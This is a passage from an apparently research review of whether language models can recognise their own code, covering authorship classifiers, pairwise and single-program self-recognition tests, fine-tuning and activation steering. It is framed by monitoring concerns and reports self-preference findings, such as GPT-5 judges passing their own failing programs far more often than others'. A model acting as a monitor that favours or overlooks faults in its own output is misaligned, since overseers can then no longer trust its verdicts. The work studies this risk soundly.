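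In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) show how much such changes matter. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software, including research code. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table gives the average over all their detectors.

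| Kind of software | Language | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.63 |
| Familiar | New | 0.42 |
| New | Familiar | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

Detectors' scores fell more on a new kind of software than on a new programming language. Over the whole test set, every detector scored below random guessing, which scored 45.7 out of 100. The best was Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker form of DetectGPT with no training data to overfit, which scored 45.0. The best trained neural network scored 34.1. Six of the nine simpler trained detectors scored exactly 18.0, the score a detector would get by giving every program the rarer of the two labels.

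Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly and allowed to reason in writing, scored 62.3 on a sample of the same test. A prompted model may therefore detect machine-written code better than a detector trained on software unlike the code being tested.

### Telling one model's code from another's

Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 templates for C programming tasks, such as sorting a list of a given length, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models answered every task. After removing exact duplicates and programs that would not compile, the researchers had 32,000 programs, an equal number from each model.

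Bisztray and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. The simpler kind learned from measurements of each program, such as its number of lines, how deeply its loops were nested and how many variables each function used. The other learned directly from the text of the code. The best of these, CodeT5-Authorship, started from a model already trained on code. They kept the part that processes code, removed the part that generates it, and added a small network that gives each candidate author a probability. The classifier used only the first 512 tokens of a program.

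CodeT5-Authorship identified which of five models from different companies wrote a program with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the best of the simpler classifiers. CodeT5-Authorship also distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two versions from the same company, with 97.6% accuracy.

Comments helped a great deal. The researchers also trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, for the same task. Removing the comments lowered its accuracy on the five models from 92.7% to 85.5%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. By contrast, when the simpler classifiers were used to separate the two GPT models, no structural measurement changed accuracy by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

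Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, turned to JavaScript in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. They had 20 models each do 250 web-server tasks ten times, which produced 50,000 programs. They also made altered versions of every program, including a minified version, with no comments, spare spaces or other formatting, and a mangled version, with names shortened by a standard tool.

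On five OpenAI models, the paper's best classifier scored 95.8% on original code and 90.0% on mangled code. The paper reports nearly identical results on minified and mangled code. For all 20 models, it gives two figures for the same classifier's accuracy on original code, 88.5% in the text and 86.0% in the results table. The table gives 83.6% on mangled code, so by either figure the classifier lost little accuracy when names were mangled. Guessing would have scored 5%. BERT's mistakes on the five OpenAI models were mostly between closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

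Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that classifiers rely on how programs are organised, and above all on how data moves through them. Across three models, the average similarity in data flow was 0.40 between programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models. But the overlap in short runs of tokens showed almost the same gap, 0.25 against 0.04, so these figures are little evidence that classifiers rely more on data flow than on token patterns. The results on mangled code do not settle the question either, because shortening variable names normally leaves text strings and the names of imported libraries in place, and a classifier could have learned from those.

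The results on mangled code also have limited relevance to self-recognition. Tihanyi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each version of the code, so the classifier for mangled programs had already seen thousands of them labelled with the model that wrote each one. A model that knows its own code mainly in its ordinary form would not have had that training.

Guo and colleagues took 2,869 puzzles from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and asked DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT models to solve each one in C, Go, Java and Python, with comments and again without. This gave 91,804 programs. The models wrote new solutions for the versions without comments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of comments as cleanly as deleting them from the commented programs would.

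Their classifier tries to separate what a program does from how its author wrote it. It first turns the program into a list of numbers, *h*. A small network then estimates the part that comes from the task, *h*(task), and the classifier subtracts it:

*h*(author) = *h* − *h*(task)

Training penalises the classifier for naming the wrong model from *h*(author). It also penalises differences in *h*(task) between solutions to the same puzzle, which should share only the task. On Java without comments, *h*(task) alone identified the author 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four models. The classifier scored 92.7% on the full *h* and 93.2% on *h*(author), so the subtraction added little.

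Average F1 was 98.4 with comments and 92.9 without. It fell most for Python, from 98.3 to 86.1, and only from 98.0 to 96.2 for C. Of the four models, Claude used longer names, Qwen wrote the shortest programs, and ChatGPT commented least. DeepSeek and Qwen more often joined words with underscores in Java, where the convention is to use capitals.

| Study | Language | Candidate models | Guessing | Original code | Altered code |
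|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | C | 5, from different companies | 20% | 92.7% (BERT) | 85.5%, comments removed |
| Bisztray and colleagues | C | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 50% | 94.8% (BERT) | 91.6%, comments removed |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 5, all from OpenAI | 20% | 95.8% | 90.0%, names shortened |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 20 | 5% | 86.0% | 83.6%, names shortened |
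| Guo and colleagues | C, Go, Java, Python | 4 | 25% | 98.4 (F1, with comments) | 92.9 (F1, written without comments) |

Bisztray and colleagues call comments the richest single cue, while Tihanyi and colleagues stress structure. These findings are compatible because a program contains several cues to its author. A classifier will use comments if they are present, and one trained without them can learn other coding habits. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier could still identify the author of most normalised Python programs, which is consistent with this explanation.

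A more serious worry is that the classifiers learned each model's usual answer to a particular task instead of its general style. Bisztray and colleagues generated about 13 tasks from each template, and they describe no step to prevent programs from the same template from appearing in both the training and test sets. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on 228 puzzles that the classifier had never seen. Tihanyi and colleagues ran a separate test on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, and accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points.

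A model's style also carries over between programming languages to some extent. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on three languages and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy on code without comments ranged from 69.7% for Python to 90.3% for C. With comments, accuracy was at least 90% for every language, which suggests that the English in a model's comments varies less across programming languages than its code does.

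### When there are more models and more kinds of code

All three studies used a closed set, in which the classifier chooses from a fixed list of models that always includes the program's author. It would therefore attribute a program by an unlisted model to one of the models on the list. Each study also used a single kind of task and standard instructions, while a coding agent works on existing software and often has to follow the project's style rules.

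AICD Bench contains two million programs in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models from 11 families. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Google's Gemini models. Classifiers had to identify which family wrote a program, or whether a person did. The best one scored a macro-F1 of 32.8, against 5.7 for random guessing, which is still too low to be of much practical use for tracing a program to its source.

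Models missing from the training data were even harder to identify, including when the data contained others from the same family. Average macro-F1 was 0.15 on models in the training data and 0.05 on new ones. Several very weak classifiers pull both averages down, and Orel and colleagues were not trying to get the best possible scores. But the drop suggests that what a classifier learns about some members of a family transfers poorly to others. This matters for monitors because developers replace their models every few months, and a new model's code may not resemble its predecessor's.

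Part of the difficulty comes from labelling programs by model family. The best classifier correctly identified 80.7% of the programs from the OpenAI family, which contained only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but 7.0% of those from DeepSeek, whose family mixes several generations of models. It attributed more than half of Gemini's programs to Gemma, another Google family, and 47.6% of StarCoder's to humans. StarCoder learned mostly from code that people had published, which Orel and colleagues think is why its programs look human. The OpenAI result is in line with the smaller studies, since one or two closely related models can have a recognisable style even when a broad family has none.

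Self-recognition is a narrower task than the whole benchmark, because a model needs only to tell its own code from everyone else's. But the other programs may come from any model, including ones released after the recognising model was trained, and no one has shown that a trained classifier works well in that case.

### Why a classifier's success doesn't settle the matter

None of these results shows that a model can recognise its own code. The classifiers often had thousands of labelled examples per author, whereas a model asked zero-shot gets none. Bisztray and colleagues found that about 2,000 programs per model were enough to come close to their best results.

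AICD Bench allows a rough comparison between language models and trained classifiers. Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B which model family wrote each program in a sample. Both scored between 5.4 and 5.5, slightly below random guessing, while the best trained classifier reached 32.8 on the task. Letting the language models reason in writing made almost no difference. Gemini had done well at telling machine-written code from human-written code, so it was not simply bad at judging code.

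The two models had to choose among twelve labels. This did not test self-recognition, because a model might recognise its own code while confusing code from the other sources.

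## Asking models to pick out their own code

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises its own code is to show it some and ask. Barkhordar and Thapa did this in 2026 with short Python programs. The models did little better than guessing when shown one program, and when shown two they usually picked the longer and better documented one as their own, whoever had written it.

### The programs and the questions

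Barkhordar and Thapa used five main models. GPT-5 was the only flagship. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were their developers' small or fast models, and DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first. Each model solved problems from three public benchmarks:

- MBPP, with 257 short exercises.
- HumanEval, with 164 problems that each ask for a function.
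- DS-1000, from which the researchers took the first 150 problems, all about handling tables of data.

The instructions for HumanEval and DS-1000 asked for descriptive names and for comments or a description of the program, which made the models' styles more alike. The instructions for MBPP allowed comments but didn't ask for them. All the tests that compared two programs used MBPP, where the models had more freedom.

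The models then did four tasks:

1. Choose their own program from a pair.
2. Say whether a single program was their own.
3. Decide which of two programs a named model wrote.
4. Choose the better of two programs, with no information about who wrote them.

Seven more models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote MBPP programs for the third task. Every answer had to be a single word or letter. The researchers also calculated how often simple rules would have picked the right program from each pair. One rule was to choose the longer program, and another was to choose the one with a docstring, a description in quotation marks at the top of a Python function.

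### One program at a time

In the individual test, a third of the programs were the model's own and the rest came from two of the other main models. The table shows the results on MBPP.

| Model | Said "yes" to its own code | Said "yes" to others' code | Balanced accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 80% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
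| Grok 4 Fast | 76% | 72% | 51.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 29% | 54.4% | 58.8% |

Claude Haiku had the highest raw accuracy, but it almost never answered "yes", and always answering "no" would have scored 66.7%. Gemini had the lowest raw accuracy because it answered "yes" for most of the code, but it was slightly better than Haiku at telling its own code from the rest.

Across the five models and three benchmarks, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. Grok had the highest score, on DS-1000, where it labelled 89% of its own programs and 72% of the other models' programs as its own. Only that result and Grok's 54% on HumanEval remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some models may therefore have a weak ability to recognise their own code, but it would be of little use for monitoring that depends on identifying who wrote a particular program.

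GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 items. It declined to answer 5% to 10% of them, typically saying that it could not know whether it had generated the code. Because it never answered "yes", its balanced accuracy of exactly 50% doesn't show whether it could tell its own programs from others. Testing this would require the probability that GPT-5 assigned to "yes" on each item. Panickssery and colleagues used such probabilities to find an ability in GPT-4 that was not apparent from its answers.

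### Two programs side by side

A pairwise test avoids this problem because the model has to pick one of the two programs as its own. The table gives the results for all 14 combinations that Barkhordar and Thapa ran, ordered by how often the model's own program was the longer one.

| Model asked | Other author | Own program is longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
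| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 39.5% |
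| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |

The last two columns are strongly correlated (*r* = 0.93). Claude Haiku seems to recognise itself very well against DeepSeek and very badly against GPT-5. Its programs are usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's.

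GPT-5 picked out its own programs from Grok's 81.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of self-recognition because simple rules would have done better. GPT-5's programs averaged 18 lines and all had docstrings, while Grok's averaged 7 lines and only 17% had one. Always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time, and choosing the one with a docstring 91.8%. GPT-5's accuracy also dropped to around 50% against Claude Haiku and Gemini, which document nearly all their programs too.

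A correlation across 14 results could have other causes, so the researchers also looked at individual pairs. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the model chose the longer program in 59% to 87% of pairs. The exceptions were GPT-5 against Claude Haiku and GPT-5 against Gemini, where GPT-5 chose the longer program only about half the time. This suggests that it was choosing by documentation rather than length. Similarly, in the prose tests of Davidson and colleagues, models picked whichever answer they judged best as their own.

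The low scores were fairly stable. Claude Haiku again scored 31.5% against GPT-5 when retested six months later. It chose the same program as before 97.5% of the time when the two programs appeared in the same order, but only about three quarters of the time when the order was reversed. Rewording the question raised two of the low scores by 8 to 10 points, though both stayed well below 50%.

### Matching code to a named model

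In the third task, the judge received the names of both authors and had to pick out the program written by one of them. GPT-5.3-Codex judged programs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When asked to pick out Opus's program, it was right 7.8% of the time.

GPT-5.3-Codex chose correctly in about 20 of 257 pairs. Random guessing would get about 128 right and almost never fewer than 100. To be wrong so consistently, the model must have been able to tell the two kinds of program apart, but it usually misidentified which was its own. Reversing all its answers would have given it a score of 92.2%.

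The likely cause is documentation again. Only 7 of Opus's 257 programs had docstrings, so choosing the program without a docstring would have identified Opus's 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex usually chose the one with a docstring. It may have associated docstrings with Claude models in general, which would be correct for Claude Haiku 4.5 (98% of its programs have one). Or it may have treated Opus as the stronger model and attributed the more polished program to it. Barkhordar and Thapa could not tell which.

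A judge can score below 50% because it mixes up the two authors' styles or because it doesn't link either author to a style. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging programs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, found Haiku's program 77.3% of the time but DeepSeek's only 27.1%, because on 90% of pairs it chose the same program whichever author it was asked to find. It seems to have ignored the name and picked the longer, better documented program. GPT-5.3-Codex chose different programs for Opus and Gemini on 75.1% of pairs, and got both wrong on most of those. The researchers could distinguish these cases only by asking about both authors.

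In one comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than any of the simple rules. It picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs from those by GPT-5 76.2% of the time, while the best rule would have scored 52.9%. GPT-5.3-Codex is from the same family as GPT-5, so it may have recognised GPT-5's style and chosen the other program. GPT-5 also did slightly better than the best rule at picking out programs by Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, but only because Codestral often left a stray formatting marker in its code. GPT-5 was right on 72.2% of the programs with the marker and exactly 50% of the rest.

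An earlier version of this task had seemed to show near-perfect attribution. Barkhordar and Thapa put the two programs in random order, but the prompt always named the first program's author first. In eight of the ten runs, the judges scored 86% to 99%. They could have scored this well without reading the code, by matching the first name to the first program. In the other two runs, they scored 19.9% and 31.0%, as if they had matched the names in reverse. The researchers discarded all ten runs and shuffled the names separately from the programs.

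### What normalisation leaves behind

To test whether the models relied on surface features, Barkhordar and Thapa normalised the MBPP programs and repeated some of the tests. Their own example is a program by GPT-5 that checks whether several tuples (a kind of Python list) all have the same length. It began with a docstring and had a comment about what to do when there are no tuples. The main loop looked like this:

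```python
target_len = len(first)
for t in it:
    if len(t) != target_len:
        return False
```

Normalisation deleted the docstring and the comment and replaced GPT-5's variable names with numbered ones:

```python
v3 = len(v2)
for v4 in v1:
    if len(v4) != v3:
        return False
```

Normalisation kept the function's own name because the benchmark's tests call it. It also kept the names of imported tools, text in quotation marks, and GPT-5's way of solving the problem, which was to take out the first tuple, handle the error Python raises if there isn't one, and compare the others with it in a loop. Another author might have written just `return len(set(map(len, tuples))) <= 1`, and normalisation would not make the two programs alike.

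The normalised programs passed exactly the same tests as the originals. GPT-5's were still the longest, at about 10 lines on average, while the other four models' averages fell to between 6 and 8. The researchers left out pairs that had become identical, including about a third of those by Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro.

The table compares pairwise self-recognition before and after normalisation. The last column shows how well the trained classifier did on the same normalised pairs, for problems it had not trained on.

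| Model asked | Other author | Original code | Normalised code | Classifier, normalised code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 93.1% |

Without documentation, GPT-5 no longer appeared to recognise its own programs against Grok's, even though they were still longer in about 85% of pairs. This is further evidence that it had been relying on documentation. DeepSeek no longer identified GPT-5's programs as its own once their docstrings and type hints (labels for the kind of data a function takes) were removed.

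The researchers also repeated eight of the tests with named models. Of the 12 repeated tests, ten gave results between 43.6% and 57.8%, none of them significantly different from guessing. These included GPT-5.3-Codex's best result, which fell from 76.2% to 57.8%. The other two stayed below chance, and in both the judge seems to have chosen by length. Claude Haiku still claimed the longer program as its own in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, but its program was longer in only 16%. GPT-5.3-Codex still tended to attribute the longer program to Opus, so it identified Opus's program correctly only 39.2% of the time, up from 7.8%.

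These results show that the models depended heavily on features that normalisation removes, but they may also have had other ways to recognise code. With around 200 pairs in each test, the margins of error reach up to 14 points from chance, so a modest ability could have gone unnoticed. Code full of names like `v3` may also look unlike anything the models normally write. Because normalisation removes all these features at once, it cannot show how much each one mattered.

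The classifier was less accurate when GPT-5 was not one of the authors, scoring between 58% and 83%. Length may partly explain its success on GPT-5's pairs, since GPT-5's normalised programs are still longer than most. But the "choose the longer" or "choose the shorter" rule did worse than the classifier on all four pairs in the table, so length can't be the only signal left.

### Do models prefer their own code?

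The fourth task measured self-preference. The judge had to choose the better of two programs without knowing who wrote them, and the instructions told it to put correctness first and ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness. To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, Barkhordar and Thapa had both authors judge the same pairs. For models X and Y, they calculated

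Δ = P(X's program chosen | X judges) − P(X's program chosen | Y judges)

If X simply writes better programs, both judges should choose them equally often and Δ should be zero.

Of the four pairs of models tested, only Claude Haiku against DeepSeek showed a clear self-preference. Haiku chose its own program 75.2% of the time and DeepSeek chose Haiku's 64.2% of the time, a difference (Δ) of 11 points. Gemini, judging the same pairs as an outsider, chose Haiku's program 63.4% of the time, close to DeepSeek's rate, which suggests that the difference came from Haiku. The difference was about the same when both programs passed the tests or both failed, so correctness does not explain it.

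Most of this preference seems to be a preference for documented code. When only one of the two programs had a docstring, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. When it compared Gemini's programs with DeepSeek's, neither of which was its own, it chose the documented one 76% of the time. After normalisation, Haiku chose its own program in 47.8% of comparisons with DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek chose Haiku's in 43.5%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5 showed no self-preference against DeepSeek even on the original code, since GPT-5, DeepSeek and an outside judge each chose GPT-5's program about 71% of the time.

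Other studies examined whether models overlook faults in their own code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared models' verdicts on Java functions with test results. Of the five most reliable judges, only GPT-4 overrated its own functions more than those of other models, and the effect was negligible.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect. They showed judges a program and asked whether it would pass a particular test, using 177 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs at 20 times the rate it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a little under 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few judges showed no bias.

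GPT-5 might pass its own failing programs because it fails only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to see the mistake. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often the 12 judges had judged them correctly. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to pass its own failing programs. But this does not rule out a blind spot unique to GPT-5, which would make it miss the same mistake when writing and when judging. The ratio also compares rare events, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right.

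Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference was associated with both the judge's ability to recognise its own output and the length of the output. Since models tend to claim longer programs as their own, length could explain part of the link between recognition and preference.

### How far the results reach

The main models' MBPP programs averaged between 7 and 20 lines. A monitor often reads much longer patches, which give an author more chances to show habits that a reader could recognise. Models might recognise their own code better in those patches, but Barkhordar and Thapa report no result that shows whether they do. They also tested only one flagship model, GPT-5, for self-recognition, and stronger models usually did better on prose. All the programs were in Python. One-word answers also can't show whether a model has a weak suspicion, and models may answer differently if the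 question is worded differently.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) addresses some of these limits by using a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash from April 2026, and recording the probability behind each answer. The researchers wanted to know whether training a weak model to write answers that a stronger model would take for its own would make the weak model more capable. Before training, they checked whether DeepSeek could tell its answers from those of the weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models solved 100 Python problems from the KodCode dataset, and the researchers then asked DeepSeek whether it had written each program.

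DeepSeek gave "yes" an average probability of 63% for its own programs and 35% for Qwen's. The AUC was 0.754, which means that, given a random program by each model, DeepSeek would give the higher probability to its own about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On SQL database queries the AUC was 0.730, although the question there was whether DeepSeek would plausibly have written the query.

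This looks better than the individual results of Barkhordar and Thapa, but the rival was far weaker. DeepSeek solved 67.1% of a separate set of KodCode problems and Qwen solved 38.8%. A judge that claimed every correct program and rejected every wrong one, with no sense of style at all, would get an AUC of about 0.64:

AUC = ½ + ½ (0.671 − 0.388) ≈ 0.64

DeepSeek did better than that, so it was using something besides the program's correctness. That may have been style or finer differences in quality. In 61.8% of cases where two of Qwen's programs both failed, DeepSeek gave the higher probability to the one that passed more of the tests.

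The researchers also took correct programs by Qwen and introduced a single error, for example by changing "equal to" into "not equal to". On average, this cut DeepSeek's probability of claiming the program to about a seventeenth. Adding the comment "Candidate response" changed the probability by a factor of less than two. One odd comment is a poor test of style, but the large effect of a one-symbol bug shows that DeepSeek's claims depended heavily on correctness.

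The training also suggested that the easiest way for Qwen to pass as DeepSeek was partly to write better programs. The researchers rewarded Qwen only when DeepSeek was more likely to claim Qwen's programs as its own, and gave Qwen no feedback on whether the programs worked. Even so, the share of new problems Qwen solved rose from 38.8% to 44.3%.

DeepSeek strongly favoured the first of two programs shown together, which made its results almost useless. It gave Qwen's program a 77.3% chance of being its own when that program came first and 8.3% when it came second. The researchers also asked GPT-5 Mini whether each program "could plausibly be" its own. GPT-5 Mini claimed 67% of Qwen's programs at the start of training, whereas GPT-5 had claimed no programs at all when Barkhordar and Thapa asked whether it had generated the code. The different wording may not fully explain this gap, because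 the models also differ. We can't tell from the 67% whether GPT-5 Mini recognises its own code, because the researchers did not report how often it claimed programs it had written.

### Other tests with similar names

Some computing studies use "self-detection" or "self-recognition" to mean something other than a model picking out its own code. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, asked whether teachers could use a model to catch students who submit its answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to 25 computing prompts, such as requests to explain binary search or outline a database. Each model then classified texts as written by an AI or a human. Most of the texts were explanations rather than programs.

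GPT-4 and Gemini identified all 25 of their own texts as AI-written, and Claude identified 24. But the models did almost as well on one another's texts, so they were detecting AI writing in general. GPT-4 also called 22 of 25 human texts AI-written, so its balanced accuracy at telling its own texts from human ones was only 56%, compared with 84% for Claude and Gemini.

Burger and colleagues then asked the models to write informally and avoid sounding like an AI. GPT-4 still identified 22 of its 25 texts, but Claude identified only four and Gemini one. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few texts and only one attempt at each, but the drop for Claude and Gemini is far too large to be chance. A short instruction can therefore remove the cues a model uses to detect its own writing.

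In coding benchmarks, "self-recognition" can mean knowing whether one's own solution is correct, as it does in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025). Models try to solve 235 problems from two top programming competitions and then judge whether their solutions are right. ChatGPT-4o did best at judging, with an AUC of 0.84, although it solved only about 1% of the problems on the first try. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the most, about 16%, but its AUC was 0.63.

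Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ask in *Coding Triangle* whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. They found that DeepSeek-V3 became better at judging its own solutions on the hardest problems, where most of its answers were wrong, but worse at judging solutions by humans.

Neither study required the model to identify who wrote the code, so a model could judge its own solutions perfectly without recognising them as its own.

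## Training models to recognise themselves, and looking inside them

When a model does no better than guessing at picking out its own code, it may have no information about who wrote the code, or it may have that information and not use it in its answer. The difference matters for monitoring, because a model that has the information could start using it after further training, or the information could affect its verdicts without showing up in its answers about authorship. A failed recognition test therefore doesn't show that authorship can't affect a model's verdicts.

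Researchers have looked for unused abilities in two ways. Some train a model briefly on the recognition task and measure how much it improves. Others examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each token. Nearly all of this work uses prose.

### What a small amount of training changes

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three fairly small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. For each set of prompts, they had 100 examples, balanced between the model's own text and another model's, and kept 20 for validation. Each example paired the usual recognition question with the right answer, and the model went through the examples 20 times.

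The researchers then tested each model under conditions it had not trained on. They trained only on the ShareGPT conversations when they varied the test format, and only on pairs of texts in the user turn when they varied the kind of prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn, pairwise | +7 | +2 | +56 |
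| User turn, individual | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Assistant turn, pairwise | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Assistant turn, individual | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Conversation | +15 | +30 | +18 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |

Training in one format usually helped in the others, though GPT-OSS hardly changed. The last row shows how training on the other three sets of prompts affected the models' recognition of their own answers to BigCodeBench's programming problems. Qwen gained 33 points, Llama gained nothing and GPT-OSS got worse, so fine-tuning improved recognition of code in only one of the three models.

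St. Amand and colleagues describe transfer to code as weaker than transfer to the other sets, or even negative. But code looks less unusual in the averages above. The mean gain across the three models was 7 points on code and also 7 on summaries, where Qwen got worse and lowered the average.

Qwen's biggest gain was 56 points, so its score before training was at most 44%. It was picking the other model's text more often than its own. It could probably already tell the two styles apart to some extent, and training may mainly have taught it which one was its own. The same applies to Llama on the sensitive questions, where it gained 54 points. GPT-5.3-Codex made a similar mistake with code when it attributed most of Claude Opus 4.6's programs to the wrong model.

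This is some evidence that the untrained models had an ability they were misusing. But each model was trained to tell its own text from only one other model's, and the results compare only formats and kinds of prompt. They don't show whether a trained model could also tell its text from a third model's.

### Whether recognition training changes a judge's preferences

Panickssery and colleagues found that models trained to recognise their own summaries also came to prefer them. St. Amand and colleagues looked for this effect in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions on which a model judges other models' answers. Each trained judge ranked the answers it had written before training alongside those of other models.

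After training on pairs of ShareGPT answers in the user turn, GPT-OSS ranked its own text an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single answers had a smaller effect, 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. Training in the assistant turn or on other prompts, including the coding problems, had weaker and less consistent effects.

Llama ranked its own text lower after five of the seven kinds of training. Yet when it had to choose the better of two answers, it picked its own answer 31 points more often than before. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the ranking result may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, struggled to apply a two-way decision to a longer list.

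The rise in GPT-OSS's and Qwen's rankings has at least two possible explanations. The judges may have come to prefer text they took to be their own, or training may have made them more sensitive to style in general, which happened to make them rank those answers higher. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with text by GPT-OSS 120B. They used the 120B model because Qwen could too easily tell the 20B model's text from its own.

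The judges' preference followed the new label. GPT-OSS moved Qwen's text up by 1.14 places, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's up by 0.33. A general sensitivity to style would not explain why each judge favoured the text it had learned to claim as its own. The control also counts against the idea that training just made the judges better at spotting good answers, since the answers' quality did not depend on which model's text the judge was claiming.

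As in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, though, the judges may have kept choosing the style they had learned to choose, whatever the question. The training on single answers is slight evidence against this, because it taught the models to accept or reject one text instead of choosing between two, and they still ranked their own text higher afterwards. But that effect was smaller and was seen in only two models.

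Under either explanation, a developer could make a judge biased without meaning to. St. Amand and colleagues warn that models might pick up this bias from ordinary training on related tasks. They did not test whether the bias would make a monitor more lenient towards unsafe code or actions, or whether the changed rankings were more or less accurate.

### A direction that makes a model claim a text

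Training a model to recognise its own output can create the ability as well as reveal it, so it can't settle whether the model already had it. A model's activations offer more direct evidence. Ackerman and Panickssery examined activations in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They compared this chat model with its base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

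They first checked how well the chat model recognised its own text. When shown pairs of texts, it could tell its own from human ones in all four datasets, and from other models' texts in three. But it was using length as a cue. In three of the datasets its texts were longer than the human ones, and often longer than other models' texts too. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model lost most or all of its ability to tell its text from that of other chat models, but it could still tell its text from human text.

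When the model saw one text at a time, Ackerman and Panickssery counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. The chat model did so 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the base model stayed within two points of 50%. They conclude that the chat model learned its own style during its later training. They also considered whether it was just saying "yes" to text it found predictable. It usually did find its own texts more predictable, but its answers were only weakly related to how predictable a text was.

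When length was controlled, the model could no longer tell its own text from that of other chat models. This may be because it had learned what chat models' text looks like in general, since developers train these models in similar ways. Larger models may do better. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct can tell its own text from that of humans and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two.

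To find out what happens inside the smaller model, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts on which it had correctly claimed its own text and disowned the human one. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer they calculated

*v* = average activation for own text − average activation for human text

They then removed the part of *v* that only reflected answer words such as "yes" or "me". This left a direction, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's activations.

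Adding the direction around the middle of the network, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any. When asked who had written a news passage about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

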